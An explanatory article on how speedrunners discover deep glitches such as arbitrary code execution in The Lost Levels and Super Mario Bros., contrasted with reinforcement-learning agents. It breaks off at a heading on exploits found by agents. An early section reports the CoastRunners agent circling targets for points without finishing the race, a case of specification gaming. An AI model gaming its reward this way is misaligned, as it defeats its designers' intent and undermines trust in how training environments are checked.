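# Why human speedrunners find deep game glitches that automated agents miss

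## What is a deep glitch, and who searches for one?

Speedrunning is the practice of finishing a video game, or a set part of one, as fast as possible. The hobby developed in the 1990s, when games such as *DOOM* began to offer target times and let players save and share recordings of their inputs. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) reports over 5.4 million runs on speedrun.com, the most popular site for them. Many fast runs rely on glitches, which are errors in a game's program that a player can exploit, for example to pass through a wall or skip most of a level.

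Players still find new glitches in games that are about forty years old. In spring 2025, a group of them studied a newly found glitch in the Japanese sequel to *Super Mario Bros.*, known in English as *The Lost Levels*, and considered whether it would also work in the original 1985 game. *Submission #9613* (alexyweb, 2025) explains that the original has the same programming error but no level where a player could exploit it that way. About a year later, some of the same people found a new glitch in the version of the original that Nintendo sold on disk in Japan, which Time Extension reported in April in *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026). This glitch allows arbitrary code execution (ACE), in which the console runs data that the player controls as if it were program code. A player with ACE can jump to the ending or load any level. Players also find such glitches in newer games.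 *『どうぶつの森＋』海外版にて「任意コード実行」バグが発見される* (Kaneko, 2026) reports a new ACE bug in the 2002 GameCube game *Animal Crossing*.

Some computer programs play games far more than any person could. Their training can run to billions of frames, the steps of a game's clock, and at sixty frames a second one billion is more than six months of nonstop play. These programs do find exploits, but the published ones are mostly short tricks that bring an immediate reward, and few resemble the Mario glitch. People sometimes get further even where no glitch is involved. *My quest to see all of Tetris* (Grieser, 2026) describes trying to catch up with teenagers who had reached parts of *Tetris* that the automated explorer built by Grieser's employer, Antithesis, had not. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), which cites the forty-year-old Mario glitch as an example of discovery, timed agents built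 on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The best agent took about four times as many frames as the human record to reach the first badge in *Pokémon*.

### Speedrunners and their tools

A frame lasts about a sixtieth of a second on the consoles discussed here. In each frame, the game can read the controller, move its characters and draw a new picture. Top players compete over single frames. Motherboard's *The 33 Year Quest for the Perfect Run of Super Mario Bros* described a record that beat a rival's time by four frames, or 66 milliseconds.

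Some speedrunners play live with a controller. Others write a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS), a frame-by-frame list of inputs that a machine plays back. TASVideos, a site that collects these runs, compares the list to the paper roll of a player piano. TAS authors usually work in an emulator, a program that reproduces a console on an ordinary computer. The emulator is deterministic, so the same inputs from the same starting point always give the same result.

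That makes two tools very powerful. Frame advance lets the author move the game forward one frame at a time. A save state is a copy of the machine's entire memory, from which play can restart at that exact moment. An author who dislikes the result of a jump can go back, press the button one frame later and compare. HappyLee (2026) cut nine frames from a *Lost Levels* run of about 28,000 frames, and the entry lists 70,432 re-records, which are returns to a save state to replace earlier inputs. Although playback is automatic, Cook and colleagues stress that people make these runs by hand, without AI search guiding them.

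TAS authors can also inspect the game's memory. A console keeps its working data in numbered places, and each number is a memory address. One address may hold Mario's horizontal position, another the type of an enemy, another the number of the current world. Some of these values appear on the screen directly, some only through their effects, and many not at all. A tool called RAM Watch displays the values while the game runs, so an author can see, for instance, the state of the random number generator before the game uses it.

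*Glitch Hunting*, a guide on speedrun.com, notes that some people devote themselves to finding glitches and call themselves glitch hunters, and that they need not be speedrunners. The team behind the 2026 Mario glitch included TAS authors, a leading live player and a programmer, OnehundredthCoin, who was writing an emulator and had just studied odd behaviour in the console's graphics chip. The Gold Split's *Mario's Next ACE* traces the earlier *Lost Levels* find to someone outside the speedrunning scene, who posted a clip of the game crashing.

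### Agents that learn by playing

Most of these automated agents use reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a program by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The program starts by acting more or less at random. When a stretch of play earns reward, training makes the actions in it more likely, and a strategy emerges after many repetitions. For arcade games, researchers have commonly used the game's score as the reward. RL is one kind of optimizer, a process that searches for inputs or behaviour that score high on a given objective.

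A score gives an agent little guidance when points are rare, so some researchers build exploration agents, which are rewarded for reaching new situations or use some other method designed to reach them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of one for *Pokémon Red*. The program stored shrunken images of the screen. Whenever the current screen did not closely match any stored image, the program rewarded the agent and added the new image. The agent could therefore earn reward for leaving the first room, long before it could win anything, but not for changing a value in memory that had no effect on the screen.

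AI systems can also look for bugs by reading a program's code. Takahashi (2026), in *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities*, reports Fiedler's warning that AI can now find security bugs in game code. Discovering a glitch through a controller is a different activity, and the puzzle is mainly about agents that learn by playing.

### Four properties of depth

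A deep glitch is a game bug that requires exact inputs, a long setup, or game data that the screen does not show, and that gives little or no reward before the end. Fujinuma and colleagues treat a game as a deterministic machine with a set of possible states *S*, a finite set of controller inputs *A* and a fixed starting state *s*₀. Each input advances the machine by one frame, so a list of inputs *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ determines everything that happens. Using a glitch means finding a list that puts the machine in a state the game's designers never planned for. Four properties determine how hard that list is to find.

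*Precision* is the number of inputs that must be exact and the number of frames in which each can be made. Players call an input frame-perfect when it works on only one frame. In the 2026 Mario glitch, a final sequence of twelve processor instructions, one per frame, triggers the ending. The buttons held on the two controllers specify each instruction.

*Length* is the time from the first necessary step to the payoff. To perform the same glitch, as threecreepio and the run's co-authors explain, the player goes through the Minus World, a garbled area that was never meant to be in the game. Clearing it unlocks a harder second quest. The player then returns as Luigi, arranges the enemies so that the console executes a sea creature's height on the screen as an instruction, resets the game and starts again in World 3-1. The payoff comes when a mushroom finishes rising out of a block. Each intermediate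 state is a stepping stone, a point from which the player can reach the next part of the sequence.

*Hidden dependence* is reliance on values that the screen does not show. In an older trick, players swap the *Super Mario Bros.* cartridge for *Tennis*, take a few steps on the court and swap back. According to notes to a run on TASVideos, *Tennis* counts footsteps in the same byte of memory that *Super Mario Bros.* uses for the starting world, so the steps determine where the next game starts, though players see no sign of this on the court.

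*Silence* means that the steps toward a glitch bring no reward or visible change. In the *Lost Levels* glitch, the programming error first writes a value to an address that the game does not use, so the player notices nothing. The error causes damage when it occurs a second time.

These properties don't always occur together. According to the notes on the *Tennis* trick, the fastest known ACE in *Super Mario Bros. 3* takes a little over a fifth of a second, so that glitch is very short, however exact its inputs. A run of the American *Super Mario Bros. 2* that TASVideos (2026) published in July likewise achieves ACE early in the game, through extremely rapid controller input. By contrast, Dharna and colleagues point out that an agent in ordinary play of *Pokémon Red* may take tens of thousands of actions before a significant reward such as a gym badge, although few of those actions need exact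 timing. Long stretches without reward can therefore make RL difficult even when no glitch is involved, and agents may miss a glitch for more than one reason.

A shallow exploit is a bug or loophole that a few ordinary actions trigger and that raises the score almost at once. The standard example comes from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. An RL agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 percent more than human players on average without ever finishing the race. The loop needs some timing, but the targets are in plain view and each hit scores immediately. An agent that enters the lagoon by chance therefore gets points that reinforce going back, and it can improve the loop gradually.

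### Why the difference concerns AI

The *CoastRunners* loop is a case of specification gaming, which means scoring high on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Dharna and colleagues describe such behaviour as satisfying the letter of a task while violating its spirit. Whether a deep glitch counts as specification gaming depends on who set the objective. A speedrunner in the "any percent" category has to reach the end of the game by any means, so jumping to the credits is legitimate. An RL agent that pressed the same buttons would be gaming its specification if its designers had rewarded it for finishing in the hope that it would learn to play.

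Designers want to know about such flaws in advance, and agents can help look for them. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained RL agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of an Electronic Arts ice hockey game. In one experiment, the agents found six scoring exploits similar to those human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. A studio could reasonably use this method to recheck the goalie after every change to the game.

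If automated agents reliably find shallow exploits but almost never find deep ones, a search that finds nothing is good evidence only that the game has no shallow exploits. The game may still contain a deep exploit that a more capable optimizer would find. The same applies to any reward or simulated environment that developers use to train an AI system. If agents haven't exploited it, it may be sound, or they may have searched only a small part of the space of possible actions.

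### Three candidate explanations

One explanation is that the agents' search method is too weak. Trial and error keeps changes that improve the score, but a deep glitch doesn't improve the score until the whole sequence is in place. On this view, agents with every tool that a TAS author has would still miss most deep glitches.

Another possible cause is missing information. The Mario team read the game's level data and program code, watched memory while the game ran, and already knew how the related bug worked in the sequel. An agent that receives only a picture and a score has none of that information. Two machine states may look identical on the screen but differ in the one value that matters, and such an agent cannot tell them apart. If this is the main cause, the same search method should find much deeper glitches once it can read memory.

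The comparison may also be uneven. Cook and colleagues give several examples of set-ups that rule out glitches before play begins. *Super Mario Bros.* runs at almost sixty frames a second, but agents in a well-known Mario AI competition could make a decision only 25 times a second, too seldom for a frame-perfect trick in the original game. Entrants in the *Pac-Man* competitions played a researcher's rewritten version, which lacked the original's famous "kill screen" bug. Researchers also often permit only the actions they consider sensible.

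A great many human players have had forty years to find glitches, they often find them by accident, and the public hears about the successes. Players also pursue goals that few designers would write into an agent's reward. Kotaku reported that finishing *Super Mario Bros.* with the new glitch takes longer than finishing it normally, and quoted Kosmic, the live player on the team, saying that the discovery was more about "the achievement of making it possible". An agent rewarded for speed would have had good reason to abandon that route, even if it had found the glitch.

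## How does one deep glitch work, step by step?

The ACE glitch in *The Lost Levels* is simpler than the 2026 Mario glitch and, unlike that one, saves time. It works in World 8-4, where Mario normally has to get past Bowser and touch an axe to start the ending. The glitch starts the ending before he reaches the axe. alexyweb submitted the first complete TAS to use it on 1 April 2025. HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues (2026) report in *Submission #10211* that their improved version is 19.25 seconds faster than the fastest TAS that finishes the game normally, a saving of about 4 percent of the run.

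According to TASVideos, a player needs two things for ACE. The player needs an error that makes the processor leave the game's program and run bytes in working memory instead, and needs control over those bytes. In *The Lost Levels*, the error comes from a mistake in how the game stores enemies, and the player gets most of the control through the two controllers.

### Hexadecimal and opcodes

A byte holds a number from 0 to 255. Programmers usually write bytes in hexadecimal, or base sixteen, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F for ten to fifteen. A dollar sign marks a hexadecimal number, so $10 is 16, $84 is 8 × 16 + 4 = 132, and $FF is 255. Addresses use the same notation, with up to four digits.

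A program is also a row of bytes. The processor reads a byte, called an opcode, carries out the instruction with that number and moves on to the next. An instruction can be one to three bytes long, because some opcodes need further bytes, for example to specify an address. The opcode $60 is RTS, "return from subroutine", which ends the current routine and sends the processor back to the code that called it.

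Nothing in memory marks a byte as program or data. A coin counter at 96 holds the byte $60, and if the processor fetches an instruction from that address, it executes RTS.

### Six slots and a missing limit

The game has six slots, numbered 0 to 5, for enemies and some other objects. Each slot has a flag, which is zero when the slot is free. The flags occupy addresses $0F to $14. Address $15 is unused. The six bytes from $16 to $1B hold each slot's enemy ID, which identifies the type of object in the slot. The ID of a green Koopa Troopa, a walking turtle, is $00.

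The memory map by doppelganger and McFadden in *SuperMarioBros Disassembly*, an annotated listing of the original 1985 game's code, shows this layout. The sequel's routines are at different addresses, but its engine is so similar that, according to TASVideos, tricks from the original generally work in the sequel too. The listing therefore shows how the error works in more detail than the notes to the runs do.

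Some objects, such as Bowser and the long firebar (a rotating chain of fireballs), need two slots. When one of them appears, a routine named DuplicateEnemyObj creates its second half. The routine checks each flag in turn, starting at slot 0, until it finds a zero. It replaces that zero with $80 plus the first half's slot number, so it writes $84 if the first half is in slot 4.

The search has no upper limit, which does no harm as long as a slot is free. But if the first half of a long firebar has a slot and all the others are full, the routine continues past the sixth flag to $15, finds a zero and writes its number there. No other part of the game uses $15, so this doesn't affect play. The routine also copies the firebar's position to the new object. In the original's memory map, a seventh object's position would go where the position of one of Mario's fireballs is stored, so a player might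 see a fireball jump, but only if Mario had thrown one.

The player then makes the game load the long firebar again while the slots are full. $15 is no longer zero, so the search moves on into the enemy IDs. A zero there means a green Koopa, but the routine treats it as a free slot and writes $84 over it. The Koopa becomes an enemy of type $84, which doesn't exist in the game.

The glitch therefore depends on how the enemies are arranged. The firebar must be in slot 4, because slot 3 would produce $83. There must also be a green Koopa. alexyweb's method works with the glitched enemy in any slot except 0, so slot 0 must contain some other kind of enemy, or the search would stop there first.

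### From an enemy to an address

For each active object, the game runs a routine that suits its type. It finds the routine in a table of addresses. In the original's code, all IDs below $15 share the first entry, and for higher IDs the program subtracts $14 to get the entry number. Each address takes two bytes, so the program reads the address at

table start + 2 × (ID − $14).

The table has 34 entries, enough for IDs up to $35. For ID $84, the calculation gives entry 112, which is beyond the end of the table, and the program doesn't check for this either. Entry 112 would be $E0 bytes after the table's start at $C892, so the program reads the two bytes at $C972. These are part of an instruction in the routine for large moving platforms, which reads a timer at address $0747. The processor stores the low half of an address first, so the bytes are 47 and 07. The program treats them as the address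 of an enemy routine and jumps to $0747, which is in working memory.

This calculation uses the original game's code, but alexyweb reports the same destination for the same ID in the sequel. A third game with the same engine, *All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros.*, needs ID $83 instead, which would make sense if the bytes 47 and 07 lay two bytes closer to the start of its table. Nobody at Nintendo chose these destinations, which depend on how much code happens to lie between the table and an unrelated instruction.

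### Keeping the game running

The processor now executes the bytes from $0747 on as program code. These bytes normally store the game's state, and what they do as instructions depends on whether Mario has just taken damage.

| Address | What the game keeps there | Before damage | After damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0747 | Timer that stops enemies | $00, an interrupt | $FE, a three-byte instruction |
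| $0748 | Coin tally for extra lives | Skipped | Second byte of that instruction |
| $0749 | Message counter | $00, an interrupt | Third byte of that instruction |
| $074A | Buttons on controller 1 | Skipped | $6C, an indirect jump |
| $074B | Buttons on controller 2 | $60, RTS | $8D, second byte of the jump |
| $074C | Nothing the map names | Not reached | $00, third byte of the jump |

The timer is usually zero, and the opcode $00 is BRK ("break"), which interrupts the program, runs a special routine and then resumes two bytes after the BRK. According to c128lib, a reference for the Commodore 128, which has the same instruction, the extra byte lets programmers replace a two-byte instruction with BRK when debugging. Here the processor goes from $0747 to $0749, reads another zero, and goes on to $074B.

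That byte records the buttons on controller 2. If the player is holding B and Select, the byte contains $60, so the processor executes RTS. The game then continues as though the glitched enemy had run a normal enemy routine. With most other buttons, or none, the game crashes, so the player has to hold B and Select on controller 2 from the moment the glitched enemy appears. The processor skips controller 1's byte at this point, so the player can still steer Mario.

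The glitch would probably fail in the original game even if a player could create the enemy, partly because of how the game handles interrupts. The disk version of the sequel has a routine that handles BRK and returns, but alexyweb expects BRK to cause an endless loop on the original cartridge.

### The payload

The payload is the code that the player wants the console to run. It starts when Mario takes damage, which in the 2026 version happens when he touches the firebar while in the lava. The hit changes the timer to $FE, the opcode for an instruction that adds one to a byte elsewhere in memory. Because that instruction is three bytes long, the next one starts at $074A instead of $074B, and the processor now executes the bytes of both controllers.

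The players must press buttons that produce $6C on controller 1 and $8D on controller 2. Together with the zero that follows, these bytes form an indirect jump through $008D. According to masswerk.at's *6502 Instruction Set*, an indirect jump takes its destination from the two bytes stored at the given address. The processor therefore jumps to the address stored in $8D and $8E, rather than to $008D itself as it would with an ordinary jump.

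Those addresses hold the horizontal positions of two fireballs that Mario has thrown. He can throw them only after picking up a fire flower, so the player has to bring that power to this room. The game divides a level into sections 256 pixels wide and stores a position within a section as one byte. In alexyweb's run, one fireball is at $81, or 129, and the other is at $AA, or 170. Since the low half of an address comes first, the two bytes form the address $AA81.

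That address is part of HandleAxeMetatile, the routine that runs when Mario touches the axe at the end of the level. The routine sets the game-mode byte at $0770 to $02, which starts the ending. Two bytes of input and two fireballs don't give the player enough room to write a program, but the player can reach the ending by making the game's code jump to this existing routine.

The buttons have to change when the damage occurs. If controller 2 switched to $8D too soon, the processor would find that byte where RTS should be, execute it as an instruction to store a number, and carry on into whatever came next. After the hit, the processor starts with controller 1's byte, so from then on that byte also has to be a usable instruction.

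### Which buttons produce the bytes?

NESdev Wiki's *Standard controller* gives the order in which the controller reports its buttons: A, B, Select, Start, Up, Down, Left, Right. The game packs the reports into one byte, with A in the highest bit and Right in the lowest. In hexadecimal, pressing A adds 80 to the byte, B 40, Select 20, Start 10, Up 8, Down 4, Left 2 and Right 1.

| Byte | In binary | Buttons | Controller |
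|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 0110 0000 | B, Select | 2, until the damage |
| $6C | 0110 1100 | B, Select, Up, Down | 1, for the jump |
| $8D | 1000 1101 | A, Up, Down, Right | 2, for the jump |

Both bytes of the jump require pressing Up and Down together. An emulator accepts this, but the directional pad on a normal controller is a single rocking cross, so pressing opposite sides at once is hard. It may still be possible. In *TAS trick possible in realtime?*, a forum thread on TASVideos, one user recalls a video of a player pressing Left and Right together on a real console to get through a wall, without breaking the pad.

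Extra controllers offer another way to press opposite directions at once. The original game's code merges two signal lines for each player, because some Japanese consoles had built-in pads and a port for additional ones. A user in *"Bugs" due to pressing left+right*, a thread on an NES developer forum, points out that this merging lets two pads supply opposite directions. Someone could hold Up on one and Down on the other. The second-player pad built into the original Japanese console has no Select button, so it cannot produce $60 by itself. The later model of the console came with detachable pads that have a Select button.

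The original's controller routine leaves the stored byte at $074A or $074B unchanged while the player holds Select from one frame to the next, even if other buttons change. If the sequel does the same, pressing Select first on controller 1 and then adding B, Up and Down would not produce $6C. The player would have to press Select last, or on the same frame as the others. The same behavior would help on controller 2, where the byte would stay at $60 for as long as the player held Select.

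### Other payloads

The jump to the ending is the fastest use of the glitch that the group found, but alexyweb describes several others. In one, the player collects exactly 96 coins so that the coin counter contains $60, the RTS instruction. The processor can then run on through the game's records until it reaches that RTS. The player no longer has to use controller 2 for the RTS and can enter instructions through the controllers over several frames. The processor also executes the number of lives on the way, and the byte for three lives is an instruction that freezes it, so the player needs a different number.

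A more powerful version would use bytes left in memory by another game. Neither the disk system's start-up program nor *The Lost Levels* clears addresses $0160 to $01E4 in the stack, the area where the processor keeps its return addresses. A player could run a game that leaves suitable bytes there, swap games without losing the contents of memory, and then use the glitch to jump to those bytes. In theory, this would give the player total control of the console. The jump needs only controller 2, but the player has to manipulate the camera's scrolling to set the destination. Simplistic6502 and OnehundredthCoin found a smaller version that requires no swap and uses the horizontal positions of the score numbers that float up when Mario earns points.

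In a discussion on TASVideos about whether the glitched run should replace the normal record, one contributor noted that a payload could also create an axe close to Mario, who could touch it and still finish sooner than in a normal run. The site decided to keep the two kinds of run separate.

### How deep is this glitch?

The glitch works only if the firebar is in the right slot, both fireballs are at exact positions, and sixteen button states are correct when the processor reads them. People can still perform it live. The Gold Split reported in spring 2025 that Niftski, a leading *Super Mario Bros.* speedrunner, had performed it in a full run with a series of frame-perfect inputs and had beaten his own world record by more than 12 seconds.

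HappyLee and colleagues know of no other place in the game where the glitch works, so a player who starts from power-on has to get through more than seven minutes of ordinary play first. The glitch itself is much shorter. The original game's code clears the memory that contains the slots and $15 whenever Mario enters a new area. If the sequel does this too, both overflows and the payload have to happen in a single room. An agent that started from a save state at the beginning of that room would face a far shorter search than one that always restarted from the title screen.

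A player can see the Koopa, the firebar and the fireballs, but the glitch also depends on things the player can't see, such as the slot numbers and whether the first overflow has already written to $15. Nothing on the screen suggests that the fireballs' positions could form an address.

The steps also produce almost no visible feedback. Even the second overflow brings no points and no progress through the level. If the player isn't holding the right buttons, the only clear sign is a crash. Someone who can inspect the memory afterwards can tell from the crash that the processor has gone somewhere unusual. But for an agent rewarded for score or progress, the crash is a failed attempt, and training would make the actions that led to it less likely or, at best, no more likely.

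## How do speedrunners find such glitches?

### Four days from a crash to a finished run

LuigiSidekick found the *Lost Levels* glitch by accident during a casual playthrough on Nintendo's Switch Online service, and posted clips on Twitter on 13 March 2025. GamesRadar's *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game* describes one clip in which the game crashes in World 8-4 and the service shows an error message, then returns to its menu. Speedrunners took no notice for about two weeks.

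On 28 March, Simplistic6502, who makes tools for Mario speedrunners, saw the post in a chat server for NES developers and looked into the cause. It was the missing limit in the routine that searches the enemy slots, as alexyweb and colleagues explain. Most players would treat a crash as bad luck, but someone who knows the console may suspect that the processor has left the game's program, which is half of what ACE requires.

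threecreepio then worked out a payload, and on 29 March the speedrunner Kosmic posted a clip of threecreepio's warp to the ending. alexyweb, whom later credits list as web2000, built a complete TAS around it and submitted it early on 1 April. The team included LuigiSidekick in the credits. "How the hell did I do that?" LuigiSidekick wrote on Twitter.

The error had been in the game since 1986. The annotated listing of the original game's code contains the same routine, so an expert could have spotted the missing limit by reading it. But a programming error is useful only if a player can trigger it in some level. After the accident, the experts knew where to look and worked out the rest in four days.

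### A year of dead ends in *Super Mario Bros.*

threecreepio turned to the original game almost at once. He writes on TASVideos that he was confident ACE was impossible there but wanted to check. The *Lost Levels* team had just ruled out the glitched enemy in the original's levels and expected the cartridge to crash anyway, so he chose the disk version. Its Minus World also has far more enemies to work with, because the game reads some of its own program code as a list of enemies. Many of them are Bowsers, which can cause the same overflow as the long firebar.

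From April to October 2025, threecreepio tried every combination of enemies he could get the game to load, repeatedly giving up and coming back. The Minus World is underwater, where Mario can't stomp enemies and colliding enemies don't turn around, so he had few ways to move them. The Koopas never appeared where he needed them, and the later Bowsers were too far into the level to reach in time. At the end of the year he asked other experts for help, and on Christmas Day he set up a group chat with Kosmic, Simplistic6502 and Lain, though Time Extension credits Kosmic with assembling the team.

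threecreepio made the first breakthrough while he and Kosmic were going over why the glitch failed. One slot stayed empty, and the level's only Goomba could have filled it by walking to the right. threecreepio remembered that Goombas become Buzzy Beetles once the player has beaten the game. A Buzzy Beetle turns to face the player when it lands, and this one starts high in the air, so a player standing on the right could lead it to Bowser and fill the last slot.

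There was still no green Koopa for the overflow to change, but Bowser's second half writes an extra byte, so the first overflow fills both unused bytes in the way. The second overflow then reaches the byte that records whether Mario is standing, jumping or climbing. If Bowser is in the right slot, the new value sends the processor to the graphics chip's registers, the addresses through which the two chips exchange data. The team never produced the glitched enemy in the original game, so the 2025 conclusion was correct on that point, but they corrupted a different byte instead.

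threecreepio thought the registers were probably unusable. OnehundredthCoin joined after hearing Kosmic say on a livestream that ACE was extremely close but not possible. For a set of emulator tests, he had just studied what the processor reads from one of these registers at every point along a line of the picture. He worked out that in this case it would read the height of a nearby Blooper, the game's squid, and would get the same number three times in a row, enough for one instruction.

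He tried all 256 possible numbers and found about twenty that changed something potentially useful in memory. threecreepio checked each against the disassembly. One let the processor run through memory to within 20 bytes of the controller inputs, but from there it always looped back or crashed.

Simplistic6502 then pointed out that they could play as Luigi. The game stores 0 for Mario and 1 for Luigi, so some of the addresses that the glitch can overwrite shift by one byte. One of the new addresses was in the routine that controls power-ups. Changing it makes the processor jump to an address near the controller inputs when a mushroom finishes rising. threecreepio tested this and had controllable ACE 15 minutes later.

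Getting past each obstacle required different knowledge, about the second quest, Bowser, the graphics chip or Luigi. threecreepio had the most experience with the problem but had been stuck for months before the others joined.

### Hardware limits and a slow route

The glitch can change the power-up routine only in the disk version. A cartridge keeps its program in memory that the console can't alter. The disk system copies the program into memory without write protection, so the glitch can replace an instruction, and the change survives a reset.

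Even on the right console, identical inputs can give different results. The clocks of the processor and the graphics chip can line up in four ways, and the console picks one at random when it powers on. With one alignment, the processor reads the wrong number from the register. Other timing differences vary from console to console, and consoles with an early version of the graphics chip can't read that register at all. Kosmic has made the TAS work on original hardware at least three times, but OnehundredthCoin writes that there is no single way it should behave there.

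The route is slow because the workarounds take time, including the two trips through the Minus World and the wait for the beetle to walk to Bowser. Even the choice of World 3-1 for the last step depends partly on the game's memory. The mountain scenery in Worlds 1-1, 4-1 and 6-1 puts a number in memory that freezes the processor when the processor reaches it, and the only power-up in World 8-1 is halfway through the level.

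HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* gives 5 minutes and 15 seconds for the shortest route. The fastest normal run by a person took 4 minutes and 54.365 seconds, about 21 seconds less, on 3 June 2026, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest completion of Super Mario Bros. (Any%)*. The judge who accepted the ACE run on TASVideos remarked that runs in this category are rarely slower than the ordinary one.

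### Chance finds and glitches without a use

In *Your glitch discoveries*, a thread on the TASVideos forum, a TAS author known as Mugg lists 17 glitches and explains how each was found. About seven of the discoveries began by chance, several of them during casual play. This count is only a rough guide to how often luck matters, because Mugg left out finds that seemed insignificant, and someone who works on a game for months has more accidents than an ordinary player.

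While messing around on a livestream after a run of *Mario & Luigi: Superstar Saga*, Mugg triggered an odd effect, didn't know what had happened and dismissed it. The effect turned up again during work on a TAS. This time Mugg experimented with it and found a second glitch. Experimenting with that one led to a way to teleport by whole screens, and then to a skip of half the game. Mugg couldn't have known at the start that the first effect would lead anywhere.

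Speedrunners also remember glitches that don't save time. In 2018, HappyLee found a way through a wall in World 8-4 of *The Lost Levels*. It reached the next pipe at exactly the same time as the existing route, so there was no reason to use it. HappyLee and colleagues used it in their 2026 ACE run. A glitch that Mugg found by chance in *Super Mario Land* became useful only in a later run, where it saved about a second.

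Stale Reference Manipulation (SRM) is a glitch in the 3D game *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* that exploits the way the game stores its characters and objects, which programmers call actors. According to the guide on ZeldaSpeedRuns, the game can remove an actor from memory while it is still attached to another one. The game then keeps writing the missing actor's position and angle to its old place in memory, where something else may now be stored. Players control what is stored there by dropping bombs, breaking pots and moving between rooms, and they control which numbers the game writes by adjusting the position and angle.

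Runners first used SRM to change the contents of treasure chests, Kotaku Australia reports. Later they found that it could warp the player to the end of the game. The name a player gives the character can supply the bytes for ACE. Dannyb, a leading *Ocarina* runner, told Digital Trends that SRM, discovered in 2019, provided a powerful way to redirect the game to those bytes. According to the TASVideos page for one run, MrCheeze was mainly responsible for turning the glitch into a fast route to the credits.

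Luck and preparation can contribute to the same find. In *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes*, Scott (2024) reports that in January 2024 dannyb accidentally found a much faster route for an *Ocarina* category that bans SRM. The discovery built on work that began in 2017.

### Predicting glitches from how games work

Hunters also have theories about where programs are likely to fail. Mugg tests what happens when two events occur at the same time, such as dying while pausing or collecting an item while entering a new area. In *Bubble Ghost*, the player guides a bubble from room to room. The game updates the bubble's starting position as soon as it touches an exit. If the bubble bursts at that moment, it reappears in the old room but at the new starting position, on the other side.

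Such hunches can cover kinds of programming weakness that standard classifications leave out. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (2024), a study of the glitches speedrunners exploit, found evidence for seven such kinds. Some glitches resemble ordinary software bugs, while others seem specific to games, such as those that exploit faulty object boundaries.

Hunters who understand a game's code can turn an odd glitch into a route. Mugg had known since about 2008 that rapid pausing could garble the levels in *Super Mario Land 2*, and noticed stranger effects in 2011. Another hunter, Spikeman, later explained that the glitch could make the game execute bytes from working memory. With help from the TAS author Masterjun, Mugg arranged those bytes so that the game jumped to its own ending routine. In the *Super Mario Bros.* project, the disassembly was just as useful for ruling out possibilities,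 because threecreepio could see what each possible change would do to the game's code.

A known glitch may also work in another game that shares the same code. *FDS All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros. "game end glitch" in 05:09.690* (8BitPlumber, KingKappa and colleagues, 2025) applies the *Lost Levels* glitch to a 1986 promotional game for a Japanese broadcaster. That game's World 8-4 comes almost directly from *Lost Levels*, but the firebar has to load into slot 3 instead of slot 4.

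That required a new setup. The level is a maze that repeats when the player takes a wrong turn, so Mario deliberately takes one to load the firebar twice. On the second pass, he shoots a winged Koopa to free slot 3 and stomps on another to turn it into the green Koopa that the glitch needs. The speedrunners knew from the start what they were trying to produce, but still had to work out how to arrange the enemies.

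Speedrunners sometimes find a use for a glitch by trying it in another version of the same game. Kosmic had found a warp glitch in *The Lost Levels* that seemed to lead nowhere useful. GamesRadar reports that within 24 hours of his livestream about it, Simplistic6502 found a use for it in the Super Nintendo version, which lets players save and quit.

Other searches start from the desired effect and work backwards. *Glitch Hunting* gives the example of a hunter who hopes to skip a boss by leaving the playable area. The hunter first edits the game to put the character outside, then checks whether that skips the fight. If it doesn't, there is no point in looking for a way out.

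OnehundredthCoin used this kind of reasoning in 2023 to run his own code in the cartridge version of *Super Mario Bros.* In his notes on TASVideos, he explains that he couldn't find suitable bytes to control within the game, and that the game clears almost all of its memory when it starts. So he looked for the few areas it doesn't clear and for another game that could fill them.

*Tennis* could set the starting world, as in the older trick, but it erases the area of memory he wanted for the payload. He already had total control of *Super Mario Bros. 3*, so he could use that game to set the world and store the payload. He then swapped cartridges and started in the 23rd world, though players normally see only eight. There, defeating Bowser with fireballs eventually sends the processor to the payload. Speedrun rules normally ban cartridge swaps, so the 2026 team still had to show that it could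 be done without one.

### Testing ideas with tools

Watching a game's memory can reveal effects that are hard to see on the screen. While looking for ways through walls in the Game Boy game *Trip World*, Mugg watched the memory address that holds the character's horizontal speed. Some enemies push the character sideways and raise that speed for a single frame, which is occasionally enough to put the character inside a wall. Mugg also noticed that the speed changed differently after pauses of different lengths. The game reduces speed every sixteenth frame, so a player who pauses on those frames can avoid slowing down.

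A glitch in *Super Mario Land 2* takes the player to an area that the game builds from unrelated data in memory. Each block there represents one memory address, and breaking a block changes the value at that address. A fellow glitch hunter, andymac, gave Mugg a map but repeatedly said there was no use in looking around. Mugg kept looking because broken blocks had made the screen flash, lowered gravity or started the level scrolling. Eventually Mugg found an address that makes the game finish when a level starts or restarts, and a path to reach it.

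Save states make it easy to test a guess many times. *Glitch Hunting* gives a first-hand example from *Moomin's Tale*, in which the glitch hunter wanted to cross a gap that is normally too wide to jump. A fruit in the game increases speed and jumping distance, and the character's picture sometimes flickers between falling and landing at the edge of a platform. The hunter guessed that a character at the edge might be able to jump again, made a save state before the gap and tried repeatedly until it worked. The hunter then timed both routes to check whether the shortcut was faster.

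OnehundredthCoin tested the 256 numbers from the graphics chip in a similar way. His own emulator couldn't run disk games, so instead of using a save state as he normally would, he copied the contents of memory from another emulator and started each test from that copy. This let him check every possible outcome without replaying the game or arranging the Blooper by hand each time.

An emulator can also mislead its users. OnehundredthCoin's 2023 cartridge-swap run worked in his emulator but crashed on a real console. He modified a copy of the game to show where it crashed, but the first test pointed to the wrong cause, apparently because its special cartridge behaved differently from an ordinary one. The emulator was in fact handling an undocumented processor instruction incorrectly, which left the wrong number for the processor to execute next. The run had held B at the crucial moment to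 produce the number the emulator needed. Holding A instead produced the right number on the console, and the glitch worked.

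## What exploits have automated agents found in games?

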